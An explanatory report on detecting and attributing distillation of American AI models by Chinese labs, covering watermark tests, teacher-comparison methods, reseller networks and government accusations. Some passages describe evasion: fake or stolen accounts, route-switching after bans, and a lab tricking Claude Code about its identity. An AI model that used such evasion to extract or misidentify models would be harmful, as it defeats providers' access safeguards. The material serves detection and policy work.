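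Stronger defenses also cost the provider money. Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. It also says that AI companies often have an incentive to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers. But when a suspected account belongs to a competitor, the provider has an incentive to accuse it too readily. An official who receives a provider's list of suspects should therefore ask how the provider chose them, and how many accounts it flagged and later cleared.

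## Testing the suspected copy for traces of the original model

Usage records can show that 3 million answers went to the Shenzhen company's accounts, but not what the company did with them. To find out whether it trained its own model on the answers, somebody has to examine that model.

H.R. 8283 may not strictly require finding traces of the American model in a rival's model, because the better reading of its definition is that collecting answers for training is enough. But a trace would be good evidence that the answers were collected for that purpose. When the requests look like ordinary traffic, as Moonshot's rerouted customer requests did, a trace may be the only evidence of training available to outsiders.

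### How a watermark reaches the student

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A model often has several tokens that would work equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about the weather. In one common scheme, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to put a quarter of the vocabulary on a marked list, then makes the tokens on that list slightly more likely to come next. The list changes at every position, so no particular words stand out to readers. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many tokens fall on them, which should be about a quarter in unmarked text and more in watermarked text.

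A student trained on marked text learns a weak version of the pattern. Training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's tokens, and more than a quarter of those tokens were on the marked lists. When the same few preceding tokens appear again, the student is slightly more likely to choose the same next token.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that this trace is detectable. They had Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 marked instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the older Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the mark when only 5% of the training text carried it. The chance of so strong a result from a model that hadn't trained on marked text was less than 1 in 100,000. With only the student's written answers, they needed about 10% of the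 training text to be marked. In both cases, the tester didn't know which texts the student had trained on.

### A worked watermark test

Suppose a tester collects 10,000 tokens from the Shenzhen company's new model and finds 2,700 of them on the marked lists. If a quarter of tokens fall on those lists by chance, she would expect about 2,500.

z = (2700 − 2500) / √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.6

The denominator, about 43, is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically differs from 2,500 by chance. Her count is 4.6 standard deviations above 2,500. A model that had not been trained on the marked text would produce a count that high about twice in a million tests.

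The chance of innocence also depends on how plausible the accusation was beforehand and how many models she tried, so it can't be read directly from the two-in-a-million figure. If she checked 200 models against 50 keys, she would expect about 0.02 results this extreme by luck, which is still reassuring. But if she had accepted any result with a 1% chance of arising by luck, she would expect about 100 false alarms.

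The calculation also assumes that the tokens are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the model reuses stock phrases, so that each combination of preceding tokens and next token appears 20 times. The 10,000 tokens then contain only 500 separate pieces of evidence. She should expect 125 of them to be on the marked lists and has found 135, which gives a z of about 1.0. A z at least that high would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

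Sander and colleagues found that failing to remove repeats properly can ruin a test. When they scored innocent models this way, the text-only test gave an average p-value (the chance of getting a result this strong by luck) below 10⁻³⁰, when it should have been about 0.5. The average rose to 0.42 when they counted each combination once and skipped any that appeared in the prompt, since a student can copy marked words from a prompt without having trained on them.

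Even with independent tokens, the choice of formula matters. A more cautious one in Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, puts an upper limit on the p-value:

p = exp(−2 × 10,000 × (0.27 − 0.25)²) ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,000 for the same 2,700 tokens. An official who receives a p-value should therefore ask which formula the tester used and how she handled repeats.

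### Finding the mark in newer students

Reasoning traces can carry watermarks too. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) distilled a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model into a 3-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-3B, using about 2,000 to 2,400 worked math solutions per watermark. All three watermarks they tried, including Google's SynthID, left a clear trace in the student. The students also improved about as much as one trained on unmarked solutions, so a copier wouldn't notice anything wrong. But the researchers had the student's weights and the exact solutions it had trained on, which real investigators will rarely have.

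In *Watermark Basins*, published in October 2026, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues describe a test that needs only the suspect's answers. They feed the answers to a small, clean model and calculate how training on them would change its weights. They do the same with text the teacher wrote under its real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys, and remove the changes that clean models' text also produces. If the suspect's changes match the real key's better than every decoy's, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. This largely avoids the independence problem, because repeated phrases affect the decoys as much as the real key.

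The evaluation of the new test covered 1,200 student models built from 24 base models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 text-only method detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. In a separate check, the new test flagged none of 50 students trained on unmarked text from the same teacher, so it seems to detect the watermark and not just a general resemblance to the teacher.

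The results depend heavily on what the copier does and what the tester asks. These figures are for the hardest watermark setting and a 1% false positive rate, so a test no better than chance would detect about 1%. All the students learned from math problems. Some rows cover different groups of students, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Students detected |
|---|---|
| Tester asks similar math problems | 83% |
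| Tester asks grade-school math problems | 10% |
| Tester asks for code | 4% |
| Copier compresses the student to 8-bit numbers | 99% |
| Copier continues with reinforcement learning | 93–100% |
| Copier continues training on clean reasoning examples | 1% |
| The same students, tested using their weights and the original training text | 95% |

The test also did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked. A copier could therefore defeat it by mixing in plenty of other data or by training further on clean examples, and good developers do both anyway. The tester has to guess what the student learned, though the provider's usage records help by showing what the suspected accounts asked about.

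### Claude's watermark

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in 2026 to comply with EU law rather than to catch copiers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark uses a version of SynthID, which changes only the source of randomness used to choose between suitable words. Chang and colleagues detected 96% of student models trained on SynthID-marked text, at a 1% false positive rate. Claude's watermark may well survive distillation too, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

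The watermark has three weaknesses as evidence against the companies Anthropic has accused. One is that it dates from August, so it can't confirm the accusations Anthropic made in February or most of those it made in September.

The mark is also weak in code, the output that interests copiers most. Code often has to be exact, which leaves Claude few free choices that could carry the mark. The Shenzhen company's 3 million programming solutions would carry most of their mark in comments and explanations, so a student model trained on the code alone might show almost no trace of it.

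Finally, every customer's text carries the same mark, so detecting it can't connect the rival's model to the 2,000 false accounts.

A copier may also be able to weaken the mark through the API. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text from several older models may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model varies its word choice. The page also calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive". Access to the detector is limited, but regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers can apply for it, so someone outside Anthropic could check a result.

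### Stronger marks and planted answers

Xu and colleagues designed a watermark to survive training, which ordinary watermarks do only by accident. Their system uses a small model in place of the student to estimate which marked tokens a student would learn most readily, and boosts those tokens. They tested it on math, conversation and code, with students of about 3 billion parameters. On grade-school math, it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy.

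This is an improvement, but 0.01 is far too weak to support an accusation on its own. Making the mark stronger makes the teacher worse. In the strong setting that Xu and colleagues used to test mixed training data, the teacher got only 52% of the problems right, and no company would sell a model that performed so poorly to ordinary customers. They expect providers to use such marks only on traffic they already suspect.

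The method grew out of antidistillation sampling, which picks tokens that make a student model perform worse after training on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting the teacher's reasoning so that its answers stay correct but students learn less from it. The rewriting can also plant a signature, which the paper reports detecting with "essentially no false alarms." Altering answers as a defense creates problems for innocent users, but a signature that leaves the answers correct seems fairly harmless.

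A provider could also plant a made-up fact. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained on plausible passages about invented things remembers the details, which anyone can check by questioning the model through an API. The method was meant to protect copyrighted text, but the same idea could work for a model's answers.

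For example, a provider might tell a group of suspected accounts about an invented lighthouse, with a made-up builder, date, height, color and island. If each detail had 20 equally plausible versions, a model guessing at random would get all five right once in 3.2 million tries. The provider could give each group a different lighthouse to connect the student to particular accounts, which isn't possible with Claude's watermark.

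This method would require the provider to lie to people, some of whom may be innocent. A copier who collects only programming solutions would also probably discard the answer about the lighthouse, so the marker would have to be something like an odd but harmless variable name, repeated often enough for the student model to learn it. The marker would stop being useful as soon as somebody posted it online.

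### Comparing the suspect with possible teachers

Most existing models learned from unmarked text, so investigators want a test that works without a watermark. Showing that the suspect writes like the teacher does not by itself show copying, because many models write alike and some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, whose co-authors include an OpenAI employee, deal with this by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they measure how much better the newer version predicts that teacher's answers:

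score = (earlier version's loss) − (suspect's loss)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Shenzhen company's old model has an average loss of 1.40 per token on Claude's answers and its new one has 1.05. Claude's score is the difference, 0.35. On another American model's answers, the loss falls from 1.30 to 1.15, for a score of 0.15. Both scores are above zero because the new model is better overall, but Claude's is 0.20 higher. The test is positive for distillation only if this gap is large enough on two separate sets of questions.

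Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models from three known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. Their method, which compares a suspected copy with its earlier version, picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. When they used only the suspect's raw predictions, without that comparison, they never identified the right teacher for students of two of the three teachers. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven publicly released models that had learned from it.

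In those experiments, one of the candidates was always the teacher. An investigator also needs to know how often the test identifies a candidate as the teacher when none of them is.

| Students tested | Correctly detected | Falsely accused with the true teacher removed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 trained for the study, teacher represented in calibration | 13 | 0 |
| 19 trained for the study, teacher new to the test | 13 | 5 |
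| 7 public models trained on DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 0 |

Five false accusations in 19 is far too high an error rate for a sanctions case. These errors occurred when the researchers had set the threshold using other teacher models, and an investigator looking at a new American model might well have to do the same.

The method also failed completely when it used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Outsiders would therefore struggle to run it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which hide most of the reasoning. The companies could run it privately with the full reasoning, but nobody else could repeat the test.

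Style can provide a further clue. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use characters outside the basic English set more often than other models do. Rawat and colleagues found signs of this pattern in all four student models they trained on o1. They also got statistically significant results, though with smaller effects, for three of Google's Gemma models, which they had chosen as innocent comparisons. They sensibly treat the pattern as a cue, not as sufficient evidence on its own.

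In a smaller study that took a different approach, Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect resembled. Their test flagged every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, meaning it would wrongly flag about one in 50 models that weren't distilled. They used only one teacher and one type of suspect, so it's too early to say how well the test would work on a model with an unknown history.

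### Tests for copied weights

A separate group of tests checks whether one model was built from another's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends both models the same prompts and tests whether their outputs agree more closely than those of unrelated models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reran that method on 176 public models. The method identified 146 of 160 derived models and wrongly linked 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

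Those error rates are much better than any in the distillation research, but they don't measure how well a test detects distillation, because a student distilled through an API has its own weights. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of this kind that needs only text from the suspect, treats two models as unrelated if neither the models nor their weights share a line of descent, even if they behave alike. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers shared descent and distillation as separate problems, and notes that tests for distillation often depend on a watermark placed beforehand.

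A match with a closed American model would suggest that someone had obtained its weights, which is different from querying it and more serious. If the match is with an open model, the developer may only have used that model as a starting point. Investigators should still run this test early, because two models built on the same open base can resemble each other even if neither learned from the other.

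### Models that call themselves Claude

*Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reported that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, called themselves Claude in some conversations in July 2026. This kind of evidence spreads fastest because anyone can understand a screenshot.

A suspected copy calling itself Claude is about the weakest evidence of distillation. Distillation could cause this if the training examples included replies in which Claude gave its name, but a model can also learn it from conversations that people have posted online. The user may also have suggested the name. Antipov's article is about the effects of telling these models that they are Claude, and a model that has just been given a name will often use it. A model that gets its own name right isn't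 cleared either, because a copier can delete every training example that contains the word "Claude".

In any test done through a rival's API, the answer might also have come from Claude itself, as with the requests Moonshot allegedly rerouted. A tester could then find a strong Claude watermark without learning anything about how the lab had trained Kimi. A full-strength watermark should make her suspect rerouting, because training on Claude's answers normally leaves only a faint one.

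### How an innocent developer can test positive

Suppose a startup in Oslo fine-tunes a model on a public dataset of worked solutions, not knowing that the person who compiled it generated many of the solutions with Claude. The startup's model could pass on the watermark just as the Shenzhen company's does, even though the startup has never had a Claude account.

The p-value measures how unlikely the result would be if the model had not been trained on marked text. Both companies trained on marked text, so a smaller p-value wouldn't help to distinguish them. The bill's definition depends on whether a company used false accounts or broke a ban on training, which the p-value doesn't measure.

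Marked text will also become more common online. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press officer who asks Claude to translate a statement she wrote herself can end up publishing marked text. Paid workers who write training examples sometimes use a chatbot to do the job, so a dataset that a lab buys as human writing can contain a model's output. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a student model can learn to write watermarked text, although further training on normal text can remove the ability. A third model trained on the student's output could then pick up the pattern.

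The same problem affects tests that don't need a watermark. Rawat and colleagues report preliminary findings that QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, most resembled DeepSeek-R1, and that o1 ranked near the top among candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek had learned from o1, and Alibaba from DeepSeek, Alibaba's model might show traces of o1 even if nobody at Alibaba had queried OpenAI's models. The method also assumes that each student model learned from at most one of the candidate teachers, but many real students probably learned from several.

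An investigator can still learn something from the amount of marked text. A few translated press releases in a huge collection of web pages are unlikely to trigger a text-only test that needs more than 10% of the training examples to carry the mark. Tests that use a model's weights can detect the mark when 5% or less of the examples carry it, so they are more likely to catch careful copiers but also to flag the startup in Oslo. Those percentages come from fine-tuning experiments, and it isn't clear how they apply to the much larger first stage of training.

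A strong result only on the subjects the suspected accounts asked about would point more towards copying. But it could also mean the company bought the answers from somebody else, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

### What changes when the weights are public

Several Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which makes them much easier to investigate.

| Test | Weights are public | Only answers are available |
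|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Detects a mark in about 5% of the training text | Needs more answers and a larger marked share |
| Planted fact | Ask the model | Ask the model |
| Comparison with possible teachers | Possible if an earlier version is available too | Usually impossible, because the tester needs the suspect's token probabilities |
| Copied weights | Can compare the weights directly | Can compare answers |
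| Model's name for itself | Weak evidence about training | Weaker still, because another model may have answered |

With a downloaded model, the tester knows that the answers come from the suspect, and a court's expert can repeat the test on the same file a year later. A lab that offers only an API can change its model overnight, or recognize the tester's questions and answer them differently. Chang and colleagues used 1,900 questions and about a million tokens of answers for each suspect, enough traffic for a careful lab to notice. Because API-only models are harder to test reliably, a lab with something to hide has a reason to stop publishing weights, although it would lose the customers who want to run the model themselves.

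Public weights also allow a test that could connect a model to particular accounts. If the provider has kept the replies it sent to the Shenzhen company's 2,000 accounts, it can test the model for the watermark using those replies, then using similar replies it sent to other customers. The trace should be much stronger on text the student was trained on. In the 2024 experiments, with 5% of the student's training text watermarked, the typical p-value was about one in 600,000 when hardly any of the test text had been in the training data, and below 10⁻³⁰ when a tenth of it had.

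A large gap between the two results would be good evidence that the student was trained on the replies sent to those accounts. Investigators would still have to find out whether the company collected the replies itself or bought them from whoever ran the accounts.

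## Tracing the copying to a company and a government

Suppose the American provider finds good evidence that the Shenzhen company trained its new model on the replies sent to 2,000 suspicious accounts. The names on the accounts are false, so the provider still has to find out who ran them and how the replies reached Shenzhen. Investigators call this attribution, and H.R. 8283 can't work without it because officials have to identify an attacker before they can list it.

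An attribution has four links, and each one needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence that can support it | Who holds the evidence | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From queries to a group of accounts | Shared prompts, cards and timing; traffic that moves when accounts close | Provider, cloud company, aggregator | The accounts only came from the same seller |
| From accounts to a reseller | Test purchases, card payments, server rentals | Provider, banks, hosting companies | The reseller was itself buying from another reseller |
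| From the reseller to a lab | Customer lists, payments, staff logins, the lab's own files | Reseller, Chinese payment firms, intelligence agencies | The lab bought the answers later, or an employee acted alone |
| From the lab to a state | Orders, contracts, officials' messages | Intelligence agencies, mostly | The lab copied to save money, and nobody told it to |

The provider can often tell from its own records which accounts belong together. Most of the evidence of a lab's or government's involvement is in China, where an American subpoena has little force, so investigators depend on informants, intercepted messages and the copiers' mistakes.

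### From queries to a group of accounts

Activity after a ban may be the best evidence that a group of accounts belongs together. If 300 accounts stop sending requests at 14:05 and 300 others start on the same set of problems at 14:07, the same software probably controls both groups. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies' systems switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The new route may run through a cloud platform, in which case the cloud company holds some of the evidence.

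Shared registration details can be weak evidence that accounts belong to the same customer. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes resellers that register or acquire Anthropic accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers to receive the verification codes, and handle the payments. Two unrelated customers could therefore have accounts with the same card and similar phone numbers, and the card may identify only the reseller. A shared set of prompts is better evidence of who the buyer is, since the reseller has no reason to give its customers the same 3 million programming problems.

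### From the accounts to a transfer station

A transfer station sits between a customer in China and an American model. An engineer at the Shenzhen company pays the station through a local payment app and receives a key. In his software, he replaces the American provider's web address with the station's. The station forwards each of his prompts from one of its own accounts and passes back the reply. The provider sees an account with an American name and perhaps a server in Los Angeles, but not the engineer's address.

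The account may even have passed an identity check. According to Lawfare, sellers make fake IDs, and when those fail, agents travel to low-income countries to recruit people to complete the verification in person. The name in the provider's file can therefore belong to a real person who knows nothing about AI training.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found transfer stations operating openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Some charged as little as 10% of Anthropic's price. They could charge so little because they used stolen credentials, answered with a different model from the one the customer had paid for, and sold customers' prompts and replies as training data.

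Because the stations sell to strangers, an investigator working with the provider could buy access. She could send a prompt containing a nonsense phrase, then have the provider search its records for the phrase. If the prompt arrived through one of the 2,000 accounts, the station was using that account. If the station spread its traffic evenly, 50 purchases would reveal about 49 different accounts. But the station might secretly send the prompt to a cheaper model, so that it never reached the provider. And if one station resells another's access, the purchase would show who used the account but not who controlled it.

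Banks and hosting companies can help identify the operator, since somebody paid for the accounts and rented the servers. Records held by Chinese companies are harder to get. Taobao, for example, belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies the US government accuses of distillation.

Identifying the station doesn't identify the copier either. Lawfare points out that many kinds of users finance this market, not just AI companies. The station mixes their requests, so the Shenzhen company's programming problems could arrive through the same account as a student's essay.

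### From the transfer station to a lab

The station's customer list would show who received the replies, but the station is unlikely to hand it over. Investigators may have to rely on mistakes, such as an engineer using the same account through the station and from his office network. A former employee could also provide the lab's internal messages.

The earliest public accusations of this kind concerned DeepSeek. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers observed people "allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek" taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. After R1 was released, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Affiliation alone is weak evidence that the company was responsible, because someone who works at a lab might be using an American model for a private project.

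Software that the lab built for the purpose is harder to explain away. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies singled out StepFun, a Shanghai AI company, for pooling its employees' accounts and spreading sessions evenly among them. If that is right, the company was organizing the access, though the pool alone wouldn't show that it trained on the replies.

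The most troublesome rival explanation is that the Shenzhen company bought a file of used answers without asking anybody to collect them. It could have done so if transfer stations sell their customers' exchanges, as Qian found. Investigators would want to know when the company paid. A payment in March for problems the station sent in April and May looks like a commission, which probably counts as directing an attack under the bill. The bill probably doesn't cover the purchase of a finished file, which is what a payment in July looks like.

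Labs can also use one another's accounts. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through Alibaba's accounts, so an investigator who identified only the account holder would have blamed the wrong company for those requests.

### From the lab to a state

Officials can list the Shenzhen company without linking it to a government, though the bill asks them to report any foreign government help in their assessment. The link matters more for diplomacy, because the United States would respond differently to a company that acted on its own than to a government that ordered the copying.

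"State-linked" can mean that a government owns part of a lab, subsidizes its computing, knows that it is copying, encourages the copying, orders it, or uses the finished model. Ownership and subsidies are the easiest to find in public records, but they are weak evidence of who decided to query Claude. Evidence of an order would probably be a document or an intercepted message, and intelligence agencies seldom publish those.

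A government's use of the finished model is also weak evidence that it directed the copying. An army that downloads a model from the internet may have had no say in how the developer trained it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on national security, worries that American progress will help China's security apparatus through distillation. This is a good reason to care about the copying even if no government directed it.

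The obvious alternative is that the lab wanted to save money. Distillation is cheap and the lab has competitors, so it has reason to use distillation even without an order from Beijing.

### How the doubts add up

A chain of inferences can end in a weak conclusion even if the evidence for each step is fairly good, because each step depends on the earlier ones. To use invented numbers, investigators might be 95% sure that the accounts form one operation. If that is right, they might be 90% sure which transfer station supplied the accounts. If that is also right, they might be 80% sure that the replies went to the Shenzhen company, and if all three are right, 60% sure that the Chinese government knew. The probability that all four are right is then about 41%.

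0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.68

0.68 × 0.60 ≈ 0.41

Although they think each link is more likely than not, they should be about 68% sure of this account of the company's role and 41% sure that the government knew about it.

Direct evidence can make up for a weak link in the trail from the queries to the company. If a former employee produces the Shenzhen company's order for 3 million worked solutions, investigators hardly need to know which transfer station filled it. An official reading an accusation should therefore ask whether the accuser traced the queries to the company or had a source inside it. The US government mostly doesn't say which in its public statements.

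### The State Department cable

On 24 April 2026, the day after Kratsios's memo to federal agencies, the State Department sent a cable about distillation to its posts around the world. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that the cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the department told diplomats in the cable to raise the matter with their foreign counterparts.

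The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. The department may have had its own evidence, but it would probably have named the same companies if it had simply accepted Anthropic's account.

China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "baseless allegations" and said that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property (The Vibes, *US escalates global campaign over alleged Chinese AI intellectual property breaches*, 2026). DeepSeek had said earlier that it hadn't intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to a news story reposted on longform.social. That denial doesn't exclude ChatGPT text that DeepSeek may have picked up unintentionally while collecting web pages, and it doesn't cover Claude.

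According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the cable is an attempt to extend a domestic policy abroad, and later American export controls and sanctions are likely to target models and algorithms more directly. That seems a fair reading, since the cable mentions possible follow-up.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5. Moonshot acknowledged on its website that Fable was still better overall. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform" that let it switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He also accused it of training on advanced GB300 servers, some of them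 possibly in Thailand. That accusation concerns export controls and has no bearing on whether Moonshot distilled anything.

Johnson noted that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew about Moonshot's internal platform. A provider can see traffic moving from one route to another, but it can't see an internal platform. Somebody either had information from inside Moonshot or inferred the platform from the traffic, and the two would be evidence of very different strength.

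Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that AI experts had called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. They are probably right about copyright, but H.R. 8283 doesn't depend on it. The lack of published evidence is the better objection.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, objected that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, which he called "Guinness World Record stuff".

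This is a good reply to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot must have started training a model of that size well before July. It is a weaker reply to the claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of training. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot's accounts sent Claude about 30,000 requests a day during one ten-day period. A week at that rate would yield 210,000 answers, and researchers have fine-tuned student models on far fewer. Moonshot would then have had another week to train and test K3, which would be rushed but possible. Anthropic had also announced Fable in June, so anyone who got access before 1 July would have had longer.

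Anthropic's September report gives little support to Kratsios's claim about Fable, because the campaigns it describes mostly targeted the company's Opus models. The claim may still be true, but the public evidence for it is limited.

The dispute over timing matters less under the bill than in public debate. If Moonshot used false accounts to collect even a small amount of Fable's output for training, it carried out a model extraction attack, however little K3 gained from it.

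China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal basis. The spokesperson also mentioned the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and called the accusations a double standard, saying, without offering evidence, that the ministry understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

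In its statement, the ministry objected to the claim that Chinese companies *rely* on distillation. It didn't say that Moonshot had never trained on Claude's answers, though its American translators describe the statement as a flat rejection.

### The joint advisory

The 8 September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is the most detailed public account from the US government. WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, lists it as AA26-251A. In it, the agencies name six companies and say which American models each one distilled. The details for Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, come partly from SecureWorld.

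| Company | When | American models listed | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, 4o, 4 Mini, 4 Nano, 5; Grok 4 | Legal work, rule-driven API tasks, writing, question answering, coaching, agentic functions and fine-tuning, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, 4o, 4o mini, 5, 5 Codex, 5 Pro, oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering and math, including for Kimi K2 and K3 |
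| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus, Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation, and training methods, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Reasoning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini, 5 Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex, 5.2 | Coding and agentic functions, for Step 4 |
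| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The agencies' quantities are much vaguer than the lists. They count "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" overall since at least late 2024, and attribute billions of tokens to Z.AI alone. For Moonshot, CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* mentions millions of queries. By comparison, Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges from four of these companies in a few months of 2026. An official couldn't use the agencies' figures to estimate the damage, even though the figures aren't wrong.

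The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows that the companies found the answers useful, but not how good their models would have been without those answers, because a company can send many queries for a modest improvement.

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

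### Checking the advisory's lists

Some of the models on DeepSeek's list came out too late to have helped train the original R1 or V3.

| Period | DeepSeek's releases | American models on the list that came out then |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | V3, R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | V3-0324, R1-0528 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 previews |
| July and August 2025 | V3.1 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
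| September to December 2025 | V3.2-Exp, V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Most of the models on the list came out too late to have been copied for the original R1, which the agencies themselves date to early 2025. GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about eight months after.

The most likely explanation is that they used "R1" and "V3" as names for whole families of models, which DeepSeek kept updating. NIST (2025), for example, tested the May version of R1 in an evaluation it published that September. V3.2, which came out in December, could have learned from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The entry for MiniMax has the same problem and may have the same explanation. The first M2 came out in October 2025, a month before Gemini 3 Pro, but MiniMax released an updated M2.1 in December.

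This explanation doesn't account for the dates of DeepSeek's campaign. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled all these models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5 by then, and Anthropic hadn't released Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have had access to all three before their release, so either the end date is wrong or somebody merged two campaigns. The agencies don't appear to have published a correction.

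Moonshot's 18-entry list may contain two smaller errors. "Nano Banana" began as a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so the agencies may have counted one model twice. The list also includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020. It is hard to see why anybody would distill it in 2025, so the entry may be a mistake for o3.

The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, so distilling it can't be a model extraction attack under H.R. 8283, even through false accounts. Some of MiniMax's conduct may fall outside the bill too. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code to write and refine its own software, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. That could easily break Anthropic's terms, but it isn't obviously extraction.

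The agencies have a stronger case for calling DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of acquiring data. But DeepSeek's technical report disclosed that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no accounting of their own.

These errors don't clear any of the companies, but a sanctions lawyer would find them quickly. They suggest that the lists were compiled from several sources without being checked against one another.

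### What "likely" means

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets writing standards for US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a 55 to 80% probability. If the agencies were following it, they saw a 20 to 45% chance that the Chinese government didn't know. But CISA isn't an intelligence agency, and the advisory is meant for the public, so they may have been using the word more loosely.

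"Awareness" is also a modest claim. The Next Web stresses that it is different from direction, and SecureWorld describes it as an inference without direct evidence of state direction or coordination. CyberScoop summarizes the agencies' position as "tacitly encouraged but not directed", which is a stronger claim because a government can know about something without encouraging it.

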